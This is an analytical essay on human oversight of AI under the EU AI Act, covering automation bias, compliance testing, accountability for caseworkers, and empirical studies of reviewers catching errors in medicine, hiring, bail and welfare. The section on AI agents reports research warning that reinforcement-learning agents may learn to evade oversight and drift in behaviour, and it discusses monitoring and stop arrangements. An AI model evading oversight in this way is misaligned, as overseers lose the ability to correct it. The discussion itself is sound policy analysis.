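Pushing reviewers to distrust the system also has risks. Some people already trust an algorithm less than a person even when the algorithm is more accurate, and a supplier worried about fines could design screens that encourage reviewers to override the system. In the benefits office, a warning that makes a caseworker doubt every score equally could lead to more wrongful refusals as well as more wrongful grants. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore want the standards to refer to current research on how people work with AI, including research on other biases.

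The gap is wider for systems exempt under the Article 6(3) filter, because Article 14 doesn't apply to them at all. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that a supplier who claims the exemption should have to address automation bias in its written assessment. This improvement would take little extra work, since the supplier has to write down its reasons anyway.

### The missing level of performance

Article 14 doesn't specify what share of wrongful decisions a human reviewer must be able to catch, or a minimum time for reviewing each case. Corrêa and colleagues accept that a single figure would make no sense for a law that covers both hospitals and border posts. But they think the Act could still have required enough review time for the system in question, and that the lack of such a rule puts careful consideration of the individual at risk.

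Article 26 may already provide part of the answer, because it requires overseers to have the "necessary support". Someone with two minutes to review forty pages doesn't have that support in any ordinary sense, however good her training. A regulator could take that view without an amendment, though it would have to decide case by case how much time is enough.

Verfassungsblog (2025) objects more fundamentally that Article 14 presumes "almost superhuman capacities", because overseers must monitor, detect, interpret, intervene and decide when to stop. If they can't, oversight becomes a formality.

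One reply to this objection is that Article 14 can be read as a requirement for the system. If no ordinary person could do what overseeing a particular system demands, the provider hasn't designed something that people can effectively oversee, and the system doesn't comply. On this reading, the objection is a reason to keep some systems off the market. In practice, that depends on whether regulators are willing to exclude a product that is accurate, popular and already in use elsewhere.

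### Why compliance is hard to test

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two ways to check compliance. In the first, an auditor uses a checklist to ask whether the reviewer has been told about her tendency to trust the system too much, has had adequate training, and has a stop button. This is quick and cheap, but a caseworker in a benefits office could pass without ever opening a file.

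The office could instead run an experiment, giving her 200 claims, 20 of them with errors known to the testers, and counting how many she catches. If she catches 14, her measured rate is 70 per cent, but with so few errors, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 50 to 85 per cent. A more reliable estimate needs more files or more reviewers, and people who know how to design such studies. The office may have to repeat the test after a software update or a change of staff, and the results may not apply to a different kind of benefit.

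Langer and colleagues suggest combining the checklist with experiments, which would be used where the checklist gives no clear result. For decisions about benefits, there is a good case for going further and requiring an experiment whenever a mistake could make people lose their income, because a clear result on the checklist may only mean that the paperwork is in order.

They also warn that until concrete standards exist, virtually any arrangement could count as compliant, because an organisation can always argue afterwards that it chose the best oversight available. The same vagueness may deter small firms from using AI at all, since they can't tell whether they would comply and have no legal department to advise them.

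It is no easier to prove after the fact that a reviewer trusted the program too much. A caseworker who approves one wrong refusal may have read everything and misjudged the case. Laux and Ruschemeier think courts will have to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine what the supplier and the office told reviewers and how quickly the reviewers worked. If the log records fifty refusals approved at ten seconds each, an expert can say with some confidence that nobody read the files. The Act's record-keeping rules are therefore more important to the claimant than they look.

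### Whether oversight makes decisions fairer

Corrêa and colleagues claim that oversight can promote fairness because a reviewer can correct discrimination, bring empathy to the decision, and ensure that someone is accountable for it. They conclude that the Act only partly supports each of these.

The Act's binding text doesn't define fairness, but one aim of Article 14 is to protect fundamental rights, including freedom from discrimination. Discrimination is hard to recognise. In a recruitment example from Laux and Ruschemeier, the supplier treats a system as fair if it selects every group at a rate at least 80 per cent of the highest group's rate. Ten men and ten women apply, and the system invites four men and three women. The women's rate is 75 per cent of the men's, so the system fails the supplier's test, although inviting one more woman would have made the numbers equal.

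The reviewer doesn't have to accept the supplier's measure, whatever result it gives. She has to consider EU discrimination law, which has relied more on context than on statistics. That gives her room for judgement, but also means there may be no agreed right answer to check her decision against. She needs to see the totals as well as individual files.

Corrêa and colleagues illustrate empathy with a teacher who talks to a failing pupil and discovers that he has a learning disability or is caring for his siblings. A caseworker could similarly phone the warehouse worker and learn that he can lift a box once but not all day. Article 14 does little to encourage such conversations, because all five abilities it lists concern the reviewer's dealings with the system, and none requires her to speak to the claimant.

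Melanie Fink, who wrote the chapter on Article 14 in a new commentary on the Act, thinks people are most useful in conversations like this. Leiden University's *Human in the loop* (2026) reports her view that humans are poor at double-checking the accuracy of algorithmic outputs but can give affected people the hearing they are entitled to. She thinks institutions should define the purpose of oversight in advance and match it to tasks that people do well. If she is right, the benefits office's caseworkers should spend less time rechecking scores and more time on interviews.

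### Who takes the blame

The third way oversight is supposed to serve fairness is through accountability. For Corrêa and colleagues, oversight makes it easier to assign liability, because a person can be liable and an AI system can't. Critics say this is how a caseworker ends up being blamed for a decision she barely influenced, an example of what Elish calls a moral crumple zone. Fink warns that civil servants may be formally accountable while lacking the understanding or the time to affect the result, which sets them up for failure. EDPS (2025) likewise cautioned that merely adding a person is unlikely to prevent harm and shouldn't be used to deflect accountability.

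Article 14 of the Act applies to providers and Article 26 to deployers, and neither creates a duty for the individual reviewer. If a caseworker misses a wrong score because she had only two minutes to review it, her office may have broken the Act by giving her too little support, but she hasn't. Fink groups the requirements around the reviewer's authority, her understanding of the system and her working environment, all of which depend on decisions by people above her.

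However, the Act doesn't regulate liability directly, so national law and the office's own disciplinary rules decide what happens to her. Nothing in Articles 14 and 26 expressly protects her from dismissal for overriding too often, the way the Platform Work Directive protects people who oversee software at delivery companies. AESIA's guidance interprets the clause on automation bias as a reminder that final responsibility for a prediction or decision belongs to the people who interact with the system, though the clause contains no such statement. An office that put this interpretation in its training manual could later use it to defend itself by blaming its staff.

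Corrêa and colleagues want accountability, but they warn that appointed reviewers are the last and weakest link in the chain. They propose that the office specify and test each reviewer's tasks, and be answerable for doing so. A claimant could then hold the office to account as well as the reviewer who signed the letter.

### Agents that act faster than anyone can review

The Act has no separate legal category for AI agents. Nannini and colleagues argue that agents meet the Act's ordinary definition of an AI system, so Article 14 applies to them whenever their use is high-risk. They also report that by early 2026 the AI Office, the Commission's body for AI, had published no guidance specifically on agents. The Future Society, a think tank, expected the technical standards to fall short on the risks agents pose.

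When an agent prepares claims, Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee it effectively while it is in use. The article doesn't require a caseworker to approve every action, and no caseworker could properly examine them all. Whether she can oversee the agent effectively depends partly on when she checks its work.

If she reads the log afterwards, she can find patterns and undo some mistakes. The article mentions reversing an output, so it allows for later correction. She can correct a deadline the agent set too early if she notices before it passes, but she can't take back medical records that the agent sent to the wrong employer.

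A reviewer who watches the agent live can stop it, but only after she notices a problem. If she needs three minutes to understand the problem and the agent sends twenty letters a minute, it will have sent sixty before she presses the button. Stopping the agent can also do damage. If it has cancelled the claimant's old appointment but not yet booked the new one, he has no appointment. For an agent, halting "in a safe state" therefore has to mean finishing or undoing the step in progress.

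Article 14 requires oversight by natural persons, so a second program that monitors the agent can only assist them. Such a program would be fast enough to monitor every action and could pause the agent when something exceeds a limit, and the Act allows suppliers to build oversight measures into the system. But someone still has to set the program's limits, understand its alarms and have the time to respond to them.

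A benefits agent will probably need a combination of these arrangements, chosen according to how each action could affect the claimant. Nannini and colleagues tell suppliers to first make a complete inventory of the agent's external actions, its data flows, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. The benefits office could use the same inventory to decide how to oversee each action. The agent might search files freely, with its searches logged, and request hospital records within automatic limits. It could extend a deadline immediately, subject to later correction, but would need a person's approval to close a file.

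That plan assumes that the agent will keep behaving as it did when the office drew up the list. Nannini and colleagues warn that an agent trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards good results, may learn to evade oversight, and that its behaviour may also drift during use as it adapts to what it encounters. They conclude that a high-risk agent whose drift nobody can trace can't currently meet the Act's essential requirements. An office considering such an agent should therefore ask the supplier to show how it would detect and trace a change in behaviour, and shouldn't buy the agent if the supplier can't.

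## Whether reviewers catch the machine's errors

An office that appoints a reviewer is betting that she will correct more mistakes than she adds. Three numbers settle the bet: the share of the program's outputs that are wrong (e), the share of those wrong outputs that she catches (c), and the share of correct outputs that she wrongly overrides (w). Review reduces the number of mistakes only if

e × c > (1 − e) × w.

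The left side is the mistakes she removes, and the right side is the mistakes she adds.

Suppose the program is wrong on 8 per cent of claims, and the caseworker corrects 40 per cent of its mistakes but also overrides 6 per cent of its correct outputs. In 1,000 claims, the program makes 80 mistakes, of which she corrects 32 and leaves 48. She also wrongly overrides about 55 of the 920 correct outputs. The office ends up with about 103 mistakes, more than the 80 it would have had without her, even though she is nearly seven times as likely to override a wrong output as a correct one.

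That isn't enough because correct outputs outnumber wrong ones by 11.5 to one. As the program improves, she has to be more and more careful about when she overrides it:

| Program's error rate | Most correct outputs she can override, if she catches 40% of errors |
|---|---|
| 20% | 10% |
| 8% | 3.5% |
| 2% | 0.8% |
| 0.6% | 0.24% |

The formula assumes that a reviewer who overrides a wrong output always reaches the right decision. This is true if the only choices are to award or refuse a benefit, but if there are several rates, she may replace one wrong rate with another.

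It also counts all mistakes equally. If she reviews only refusals, every override turns a refusal into a grant. At the same rates, reviewing 1,000 refusals would prevent 32 wrongful refusals and add 55 wrongful grants. If one wrongful refusal counts as much as five wrongful grants, as before, she prevents 160 units of harm and causes 55. An office can therefore have a good reason to keep a reviewer who increases the total number of mistakes.

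### People and programs together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pools 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It reports differences in performance in standard deviations (Hedges' g), so that studies with different scoring methods can be compared. People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). In more than 95 per cent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, much as the caseworker does.

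The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people were better, the combination outperformed both (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54).

In one set of experiments, people who tried to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55 per cent of the time, the program 73 per cent, and the two together 69 per cent. With photographs of birds, people were right 81 per cent of the time, the program 73 per cent, and the two together 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves. If so, review works worst in offices whose staff are less accurate than the program, and those offices have the most reason to buy one.

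These experiments mostly used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, have since covered generative AI, which produces text or images, using 1,955 results from 420 papers. Again, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35). AI agents did the searching, reading and extraction for this update, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. The −0.35 figure rests on only 171 results, because few experiments tested the AI alone.

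Whether these figures support review depends on what the office would do otherwise. If the law requires a caseworker to decide, the fair comparison is with caseworkers alone, and giving them a program will probably improve decisions. If the program could lawfully decide, the comparison is with the program alone, and adding a caseworker will probably make decisions worse. Neither average is a forecast for a particular office, because more than 90 per cent of the variation between results reflected real differences between experiments, not chance.

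### Doctors who get faulty advice

Experiments that plant errors measure c more directly. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced ones. A c of 40 per cent is therefore not a pessimistic guess, at least for people shown a plausible suggestion. But the product was simulated, and a hospital would probably stop using a real one that was wrong so often.

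Training in AI doesn't always stop doctors from being misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the doctors got recommendations without errors. The other half got recommendations in which the researchers had planted errors for three of the six cases. The first group scored 84.9 per cent and the second 73.3 per cent. After adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70 per cent of the doctors chose to consult ChatGPT.

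The researchers attribute this gap to automation bias, but they probably overstate its effect. Even a doctor who rejected every planted error had to solve those three cases without help, while doctors in the other group had good advice on all six. The trial had no third group working without ChatGPT, so it can't separate the effect of being misled from the effect of getting no help.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports a simulated study of 223 health professionals that included a baseline without advice. Correct advice raised the chance of an accurate decision tenfold, while wrong advice lowered accuracy significantly below the baseline.

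*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) gives a much more reassuring figure. In a randomised trial of AI-assisted pathology, only 0.6 per cent of observations became less accurate after pathologists saw the AI's output, and improvements were more frequent. That is good news for patients, but it doesn't show that the pathologists were good at catching errors, because the 0.6 per cent is a share of all observations, including those in which the AI was right. A very accurate program can produce a low figure even if its users accept all of its output.

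In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) report an experiment in enough detail to calculate all three numbers in the formula. They gave 46 doctors in dermatology 16 multiple-choice questions each. The doctors answered alone, then saw the answer from a program called CORA, with the sources it cited, and could change their own. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones, and their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent.

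That is a clear improvement on doctors working alone. But the published counts imply that CORA was wrong in only 92 of the 736 cases (12.5 per cent). The doctors ended with the right answer in 31 of those 92 cases (c = 34 per cent) and with a wrong answer in 67 of the 644 that CORA had right (w = about 10 per cent). Their final answers were therefore wrong in 128 cases, 36 more than CORA's.

Doctors stuck to a wrong answer 61 times when CORA had the right one, and gave up a correct answer because of wrong advice 17 times, so automation bias wasn't the main reason. An office that worried only about reviewers trusting the program too much would have missed the bigger problem. However, these were exam-style questions, and a doctor seeing a patient has information that CORA lacks.

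### Recruiters and a biased program

Discrimination is harder to catch than a wrong diagnosis, because each choice may look reasonable on its own. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would filter it out. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues) describes the experiment, in which 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany each chose one applicant for a job or a loan from each of 12 pairs. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums or decided how much of a loan to repay.

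About a third of the professionals decided without AI recommendations. Another third saw recommendations from a "fair" program that did not use gender or nationality. The rest saw recommendations from a "generic" program that used both and favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers told participants which kind of program they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

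The professionals followed the two programs equally often. Those who decided alone slightly favoured women. The fair program removed this preference, while the generic program led its users to discriminate against women and Italians.

Yet the professionals hardly deferred to either program. Even when one applicant had a much better grade, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the result as algorithm aversion, meaning reluctance to follow a program's advice, rather than automation bias. The two findings are compatible because a small influence in the same direction on every choice can shift the overall pattern. If caseworkers in a benefits office often disagree with a program, the office still can't conclude that they are filtering out the program's bias.

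Participants earned only a few euros and nobody lost a real job, but the reasons 13 of them later gave in interviews or workshops would apply at work too. They put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and they wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes another hiring experiment, in which people's choices among equally qualified candidates mirrored the racial bias of simulated recommendations.

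### A trial in a real court

Decisions made in practice have real stakes, but researchers can rarely tell who was right because they can't see the outcome of the rejected option. They call this the selective labels problem.

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, found a way round part of it by randomising which cases come with a score. The benefits office could do the same. Imagine that it splits 2,000 claims at random, shows caseworkers the score for only half of them, and later checks everyone it paid. It finds these results:

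| | Paid and qualified | Paid but didn't qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworker saw the score | 600 | 40 |
| Caseworker didn't see it | 580 | 30 |

The office still doesn't know how many people it wrongly refused in either half. But random assignment put about the same number of qualifying people in each, so when the office paid 20 more of them in the half where reviewers saw the score, it wrongly refused about 20 fewer. Seeing the score also led to 10 more wrongful grants.

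Ben-Michael and colleagues applied this method to bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin, with a risk score based on age and criminal history. Showing the judge the score's recommendation reduced the share of decisions that differed from it from 30.1 to 24.5 per cent. The judge's accuracy didn't measurably change, and the score alone tended to do worse than the judge, because it recommended cash bail for too many people who would have stayed out of trouble.

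So these disagreements helped. By contrast, Angelova and colleagues found that most of the bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. The two results are compatible because the courts and tools were different, and the Wisconsin score seems to have been weak. Both results also fit the pooled experiments, in which adding a person helped mainly when she was better than the program. The Wisconsin results come from interim data in a single county. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, conclude that such tools have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions.

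### What happens at work

The best field evidence that staff can catch errors comes from a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. In August 2016, the county began giving its child-welfare hotline staff a score from 1 to 20 for each call, estimating the risk to the children. Staff decided whether to investigate, but they needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate calls with the highest scores. The county later discovered that a glitch had fed the model wrong data, often zeros where a family had a history, so staff had sometimes seen the wrong score.

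De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the staff's decisions. Staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They were experienced and making real decisions, and nobody had told them to look for errors.

The staff also had information that the score didn't reflect, because they had heard the call and could look up the family's records themselves. A caseworker who sees only a summary written by the same supplier doesn't have this advantage. The study also counts a score as wrong if it differs from what the model should have produced, so it shows that staff noticed a broken model. That is easier than noticing that a working model has misjudged a family. Most of the wrong scores were close to the right ones, so the study provides little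 evidence of how staff would cope with a serious failure.

Polish job centres had much less room to correct the program they used between 2014 and 2019. It sorted unemployed people into three profiles that determined the help they could apply for, according to GISWatch, a series of reports on digital rights. HIIG, a Berlin research institute, reports that the third profile covered 33 per cent of the unemployed and that the rules made it difficult to change a person's category. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* notes that single mothers, disabled people and rural residents were more likely to be put in this profile, which reduced their chances of getting help. In the government's evaluation, 44 per cent of job centres called the profiling useless in their daily work and 80 per cent wanted the system changed. A low rate of overrides in such a system wouldn't mean that staff agreed with it.

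The police in Durham, England, had more discretion. From 2017 they used a tool that rated suspects' risk of reoffending as low, moderate or high, and officers frequently followed its rating when deciding whether to charge a suspect or offer rehabilitation. The EDPS calls this a classic case of automation bias, but frequent agreement alone doesn't establish that the officers had stopped thinking for themselves.

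A reviewer who catches few errors may still affect how people respond to a decision. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* finds only limited evidence that oversight reduces risk, but strong evidence that people accept AI more readily when a person is involved. A claimant who learns that a caseworker approved the refusal of his claim might be less inclined to appeal, and more of the office's wrongful refusals would then go unnoticed.

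### Remedies that researchers have tested

A useful remedy has to help reviewers tell wrong outputs from right ones. A warning about automation bias might make them more suspicious in general, which raises w along with c. If the caseworker from the first example became warier, she might catch 60 per cent of errors but override 10 per cent of correct outputs. The office would make 124 mistakes per 1,000 claims, up from 103. If she caught 60 per cent of errors while overriding only 3 per cent of correct outputs, it would make about 60 mistakes.

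There is limited evidence on whether training helps reviewers catch errors. The doctors in Pakistan had taken a substantial course and still did worse with faulty advice, but the trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat. Job experience seems to help more, since very experienced radiologists caught more than twice as many wrong suggestions as beginners.

#### Explanations

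The 2024 pooled analysis found no significant effect of explanations, which many designers hope will let people see where an AI went wrong. The 2026 update found that people improved more on their own performance when the AI gave explanations, but Vaccaro and colleagues call this exploratory because experiments with explanations may differ in other ways. In a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues, which *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises, biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and adding visual explanations didn't remove the harm.

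The CORA experiment helps to explain why. When doctors were wrong and CORA was right, they adopted its answer in 76.9 per cent of cases if they thought a cited source supported it, and in 34 per cent if they didn't. When doctors were right and CORA was wrong, they kept their own answer in 92 per cent of cases if they saw no support for CORA's, but in only 34.8 per cent if they did. The difference is large, although the last figure is 8 cases out of 23, so the true rate is uncertain, and the doctors themselves judged whether a source gave support. Citations make both good and bad advice more persuasive. A link to the specialist's letter is therefore useful to the caseworker if she reads the letter, but there is a risk that the link alone will reassure her.

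#### Displayed confidence

Showing reviewers how sure the program is should direct their attention to the outputs most likely to be wrong. Displayed confidence made no significant difference in the 2024 analysis, but a more recent trial had better results. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports that 72 doctors with AI training worked through six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained planted errors. One group also saw the model's accuracy on benchmark tests and a green, amber or red rating for each case. That group scored 7.6 points higher, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9.

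The rating was the average of ratings from three language models other than ChatGPT, so the doctors were partly relying on a second layer of machines. This can work well when the models make different mistakes. But if none of them was given the specialist's letter, all three could approve the same wrong score, and the caseworker would see a green light. The trial tested the benchmark figure and the lights together, so it doesn't show which of them helped.

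#### Deciding before seeing the output

A caseworker who forms her own view first can compare it with the program's output. In *Contrôle humain, décisions hybrides*, written for the French data protection authority, Barot (2024) discusses an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which doctors received advice labelled as coming from either an AI or a person. Bad advice affected their diagnoses whatever the label. Barot suggests that the doctors may have followed it because they hadn't had a chance to make up their own minds first, rather than out of deference to machines.

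But deciding first doesn't fully protect against the machine's errors. The doctors in the CORA experiment had all recorded their own answers before seeing the program's, and 15 times out of 23 they still dropped a correct answer for a wrong one that seemed to have a source. A 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, also summarised in *AI Consilium*, compared doctors who got the AI's opinion first with doctors who got it second. Both groups did better than doctors with conventional resources, but doctors working with the AI weren't clearly better than the AI alone.

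Deciding first also leaves the office a record of the caseworker's initial answer. If that answer matches the program's in 80 per cent of claims and her final answer matches it in 97 per cent, the office knows that the program changed her mind in many of the claims where they first disagreed. It can send the changed claims to its panel to find out whether the changes were improvements. Deciding first takes longer, though, because she has to read the file before she sees the score. With eight minutes for each claim, her first answer may be little better than a guess.

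#### Planted errors

The trials with doctors used planted errors to measure how well reviewers catch mistakes. They didn't test whether seeing such errors regularly makes people more alert, as the Spanish regulator hopes in its guide. Results also depend on which errors the testers choose. For example, a caseworker may catch an award far above the legal maximum but miss a score that is wrong because a letter never arrived.

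Tests with planted errors usually measure how many errors people catch, but an office also needs to count the correct outputs that people override, which takes a large test. If a caseworker wrongly overrides 3.5 per cent of correct outputs, the break-even rate in the first example, she would do so about six times in a batch of 200 claims with 20 planted errors. Chance could easily make it three or ten, so the office couldn't tell whether her reviewing helps. If 30 caseworkers took the same test, the office would have 5,400 correct outputs and could estimate the caseworkers' average override rate to within about half a percentage point. It would then know whether review as a whole reduces mistakes, but not which caseworkers are good at it.

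## How the division of steps affects results and human skill

A test with planted errors evaluates only the arrangement in which a program gives an answer and a person checks it. A program can also select which cases get more human attention, or people can delegate one kind of case to it and decide the rest themselves. Either arrangement may work better than checking every output, but both change how much practice people get at making the decision.

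### Sorting scans by risk

Two radiologists normally read every mammogram in Sweden's breast screening programme. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers on the MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this procedure or to one in which an AI system first gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10.

In the second procedure, described in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025), one radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, about 7 per cent of the total. The radiologists could see the score from the start. For scans scoring 8 or more, the system also marked suspicious spots, but the radiologists had to read the scan before turning the marks on. The system determined only whether a second radiologist would read the scan, and the radiologists still decided whether to recall each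 woman for more tests.

| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found between screenings | 82 | 93 |

The radiologists did 44 per cent fewer readings and found 29 per cent more cancers, with almost no increase in false alarms. But finding more cancers doesn't always help patients, since some grow so slowly that they would never have caused harm. The trial's main outcome was therefore interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one, or within two years.

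*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The ratio is 0.88, with a plausible range of 0.65 to 1.18. This range rules out a 20 per cent increase, the limit the researchers had set in advance, but doesn't show that AI reduced interval cancers. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced "fewer missed cancer cases". The count was lower, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

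In the group with AI, screening found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer were found afterwards. Some of the other 65 would probably have been found at a later screening, and finding them early may still have helped. Others might never have caused harm. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the lowest-grade early cancers, which is reassuring. Sensitivity, the share of all these cancers that screening caught, rose from 73.8 to 80.5 per cent, but finding harmless cancers at screening would also raise it.

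The radiologists didn't simply follow the scores. They were instructed to recall the women with roughly the highest 1 per cent of scores unless the finding was obviously a false alarm, but they recalled only 38.9 per cent of these women. Recalling all 655 would have added about 400 recalls to the group's 1,110. Hernström and colleagues conclude that radiologists need to make the final decision.

The trial didn't test letting the AI decide. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, describes another trial, ScreenTrustCAD, in which one radiologist with AI and AI alone each found at least about as many cancers as two radiologists. Keeping a radiologist therefore has to be justified by something besides detection, such as avoiding false alarms. The review advises against averaging the results of such trials because they divided the work in different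 ways.

### Why this division suits screening

Radiologists get clear feedback. A biopsy shows whether a woman they recalled has cancer, and the cancer registry later reveals many of the cancers they missed. Among the first 80,000 women, screening with AI found 20 per cent more cancers than standard screening, and by the end of the trial it had found 29 per cent more. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists may have learned to work with the system by seeing the results of further tests, although the increase could also be due to chance.

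The task is also narrow. A radiologist looks for signs of cancer in an image and doesn't have to judge what the public owes the woman. Almost everybody agrees on what a good result is, so researchers could measure whether the new procedure achieved it.

The benefits office has much less evidence about whether its decisions are right, because no later test shows whether the warehouse worker should have received his benefit. Being selected can also have very different consequences, since a high score led to a second reader for a woman in the trial but to an investigation for a family scored by the Dutch childcare model.

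The office could still borrow the idea by using a program to set how much time each claim gets. A caseworker with sixty claims and 480 minutes a day has an average of eight minutes per claim. If the program marks fifty as straightforward and she spends six minutes on each, she has eighteen minutes for each of the other ten. She still decides every claim, but spends two minutes less on most of them than before. This is worthwhile only if the program correctly identifies the difficult claims, so the office would need to have its panel of assessors check some of those marked straightforward.

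### Handing over some of the cases

The program and the caseworker could also each decide some claims alone. For example, the program could decide the claims for which its confidence score is high and pass the rest to her, as in conformal prediction. This helps only if she does better than the program on the claims it passes on. A file with half its letters missing, for instance, may be as hard for her as for the program.

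*Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (Greenwood, Levy and colleagues, 2025) analyses the reverse arrangement, in which a person hands chosen cases to a machine and doesn't review what it does. The person and the machine have access to different features of each case. Cases that look the same to the person form a category, and she has to treat them alike. She hands over a category if the machine performs better in it on average than she does. The designer knows this and chooses the machine's behaviour to maximise the combined performance of person and machine.

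Their example is an AI agent that books flights. Suppose people never use it for business trips, because these depend on an employer's rules and an itinerary that the agent doesn't know well. The designer should then make it as good as possible at booking personal trips, even if that makes it worse at business trips and lowers its overall accuracy.

An invented case shows how large the effect can be. An office pays two weekly benefits. One is a flat €20. The other, for injuries at work, is €60 for a moderate injury and €140 for a severe one. A caseworker knows which benefit the claimant has applied for but has no time to read the medical file. A program reads the file but doesn't know which benefit is at issue. The four combinations of benefit and severity are equally common. As in Greenwood and colleagues' model, the seriousness of a mistake is the square of the error, so overpaying by €40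 is four times as bad as overpaying by €20.

| Claim | Right amount | Caseworker | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work injury, moderate | €60 | €100 | €40 | €60 |
| Work injury, severe | €140 | €100 | €80 | €140 |
| Flat rate, moderate | €20 | €20 | €40 | €60 |
| Flat rate, severe | €20 | €20 | €80 | €140 |
| Average squared error | | 800 | 2,000 | 4,000 |

Program A is as accurate as possible for someone who sees only the medical file, because it pays the average of the two right amounts. But it doesn't help the caseworker, because its average squared error on work injuries is 2,000 and hers is 1,600, and she makes no mistakes on flat-rate claims. She keeps every claim, and the office's average squared error stays at 800. Program B's overall average squared error is twice A's, but it makes no mistakes on work injuries. She hands those claims to B and keeps the flat-rate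 ones, so the office makes no mistakes.

In this example, the office should just tell the program which benefit the claimant wants. The result matters more when a person knows something she can't easily put into a form the program can use, such as what she learned from a long interview.

Greenwood and colleagues prove that finding the best machine for such a team is computationally hard in general. They give efficient methods for some cases, such as when the person or the machine has access to only a few features. A designer could instead keep retraining the machine on the cases people hand over. In their simulations, this often worked quite well but didn't always find the best machine. With program A, the retraining could never begin, because the caseworker hands over no cases.

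An office that compares suppliers by overall accuracy would buy program A. Program B is better for the team only if the caseworker knows where it is weak. If she habitually hands every claim to B, the average squared error is 4,000, five times what it would be if she decided every claim alone. Program B is therefore more dangerous than A for an office whose staff stop choosing carefully which claims to hand over, or forget how to handle the ones they were supposed to keep.

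### Detection rates after doctors got used to AI

There is some evidence that people who are used to having a machine do worse without it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021 to help doctors spot polyps. From then on, the AI was on or off depending on the date, so the doctors still did many examinations without it.

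Budzyń and colleagues compared 795 colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before AI was introduced with 648 done without it in the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the change. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of patients before AI was introduced and 22.4 per cent afterwards. The plausible range for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

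With AI, the rate was 25.3 per cent. The AI therefore seems helpful compared with examinations done without it in the same months, but not compared with the doctors' results before they had it. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that some trials of AI in colonoscopy have overstated its benefit for this reason.

MASAI could have the same problem. Its 16 radiologists read scans for both groups and rolled a die before each session to decide which group's scans to read. If using AI made them less careful in sessions without it, the standard procedure would have looked worse than it normally is. The results don't show that this happened, but the design can't rule it out.

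The Polish study can't establish that AI caused the fall, because nobody assigned doctors at random to get used to AI. Other things changed at about the same time:

- Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity for patients on their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The doctors may have hurried, and the researchers had no data on how long they spent looking.
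- The later patients were slightly younger, more of them were men, and the reasons for their referrals differed. The fall remained after adjustment for age and sex, but the patients may have differed in ways nobody recorded.
- The two centres with the highest rates beforehand had the largest falls. Unusually high figures tend to drop back towards the average whatever anyone does.

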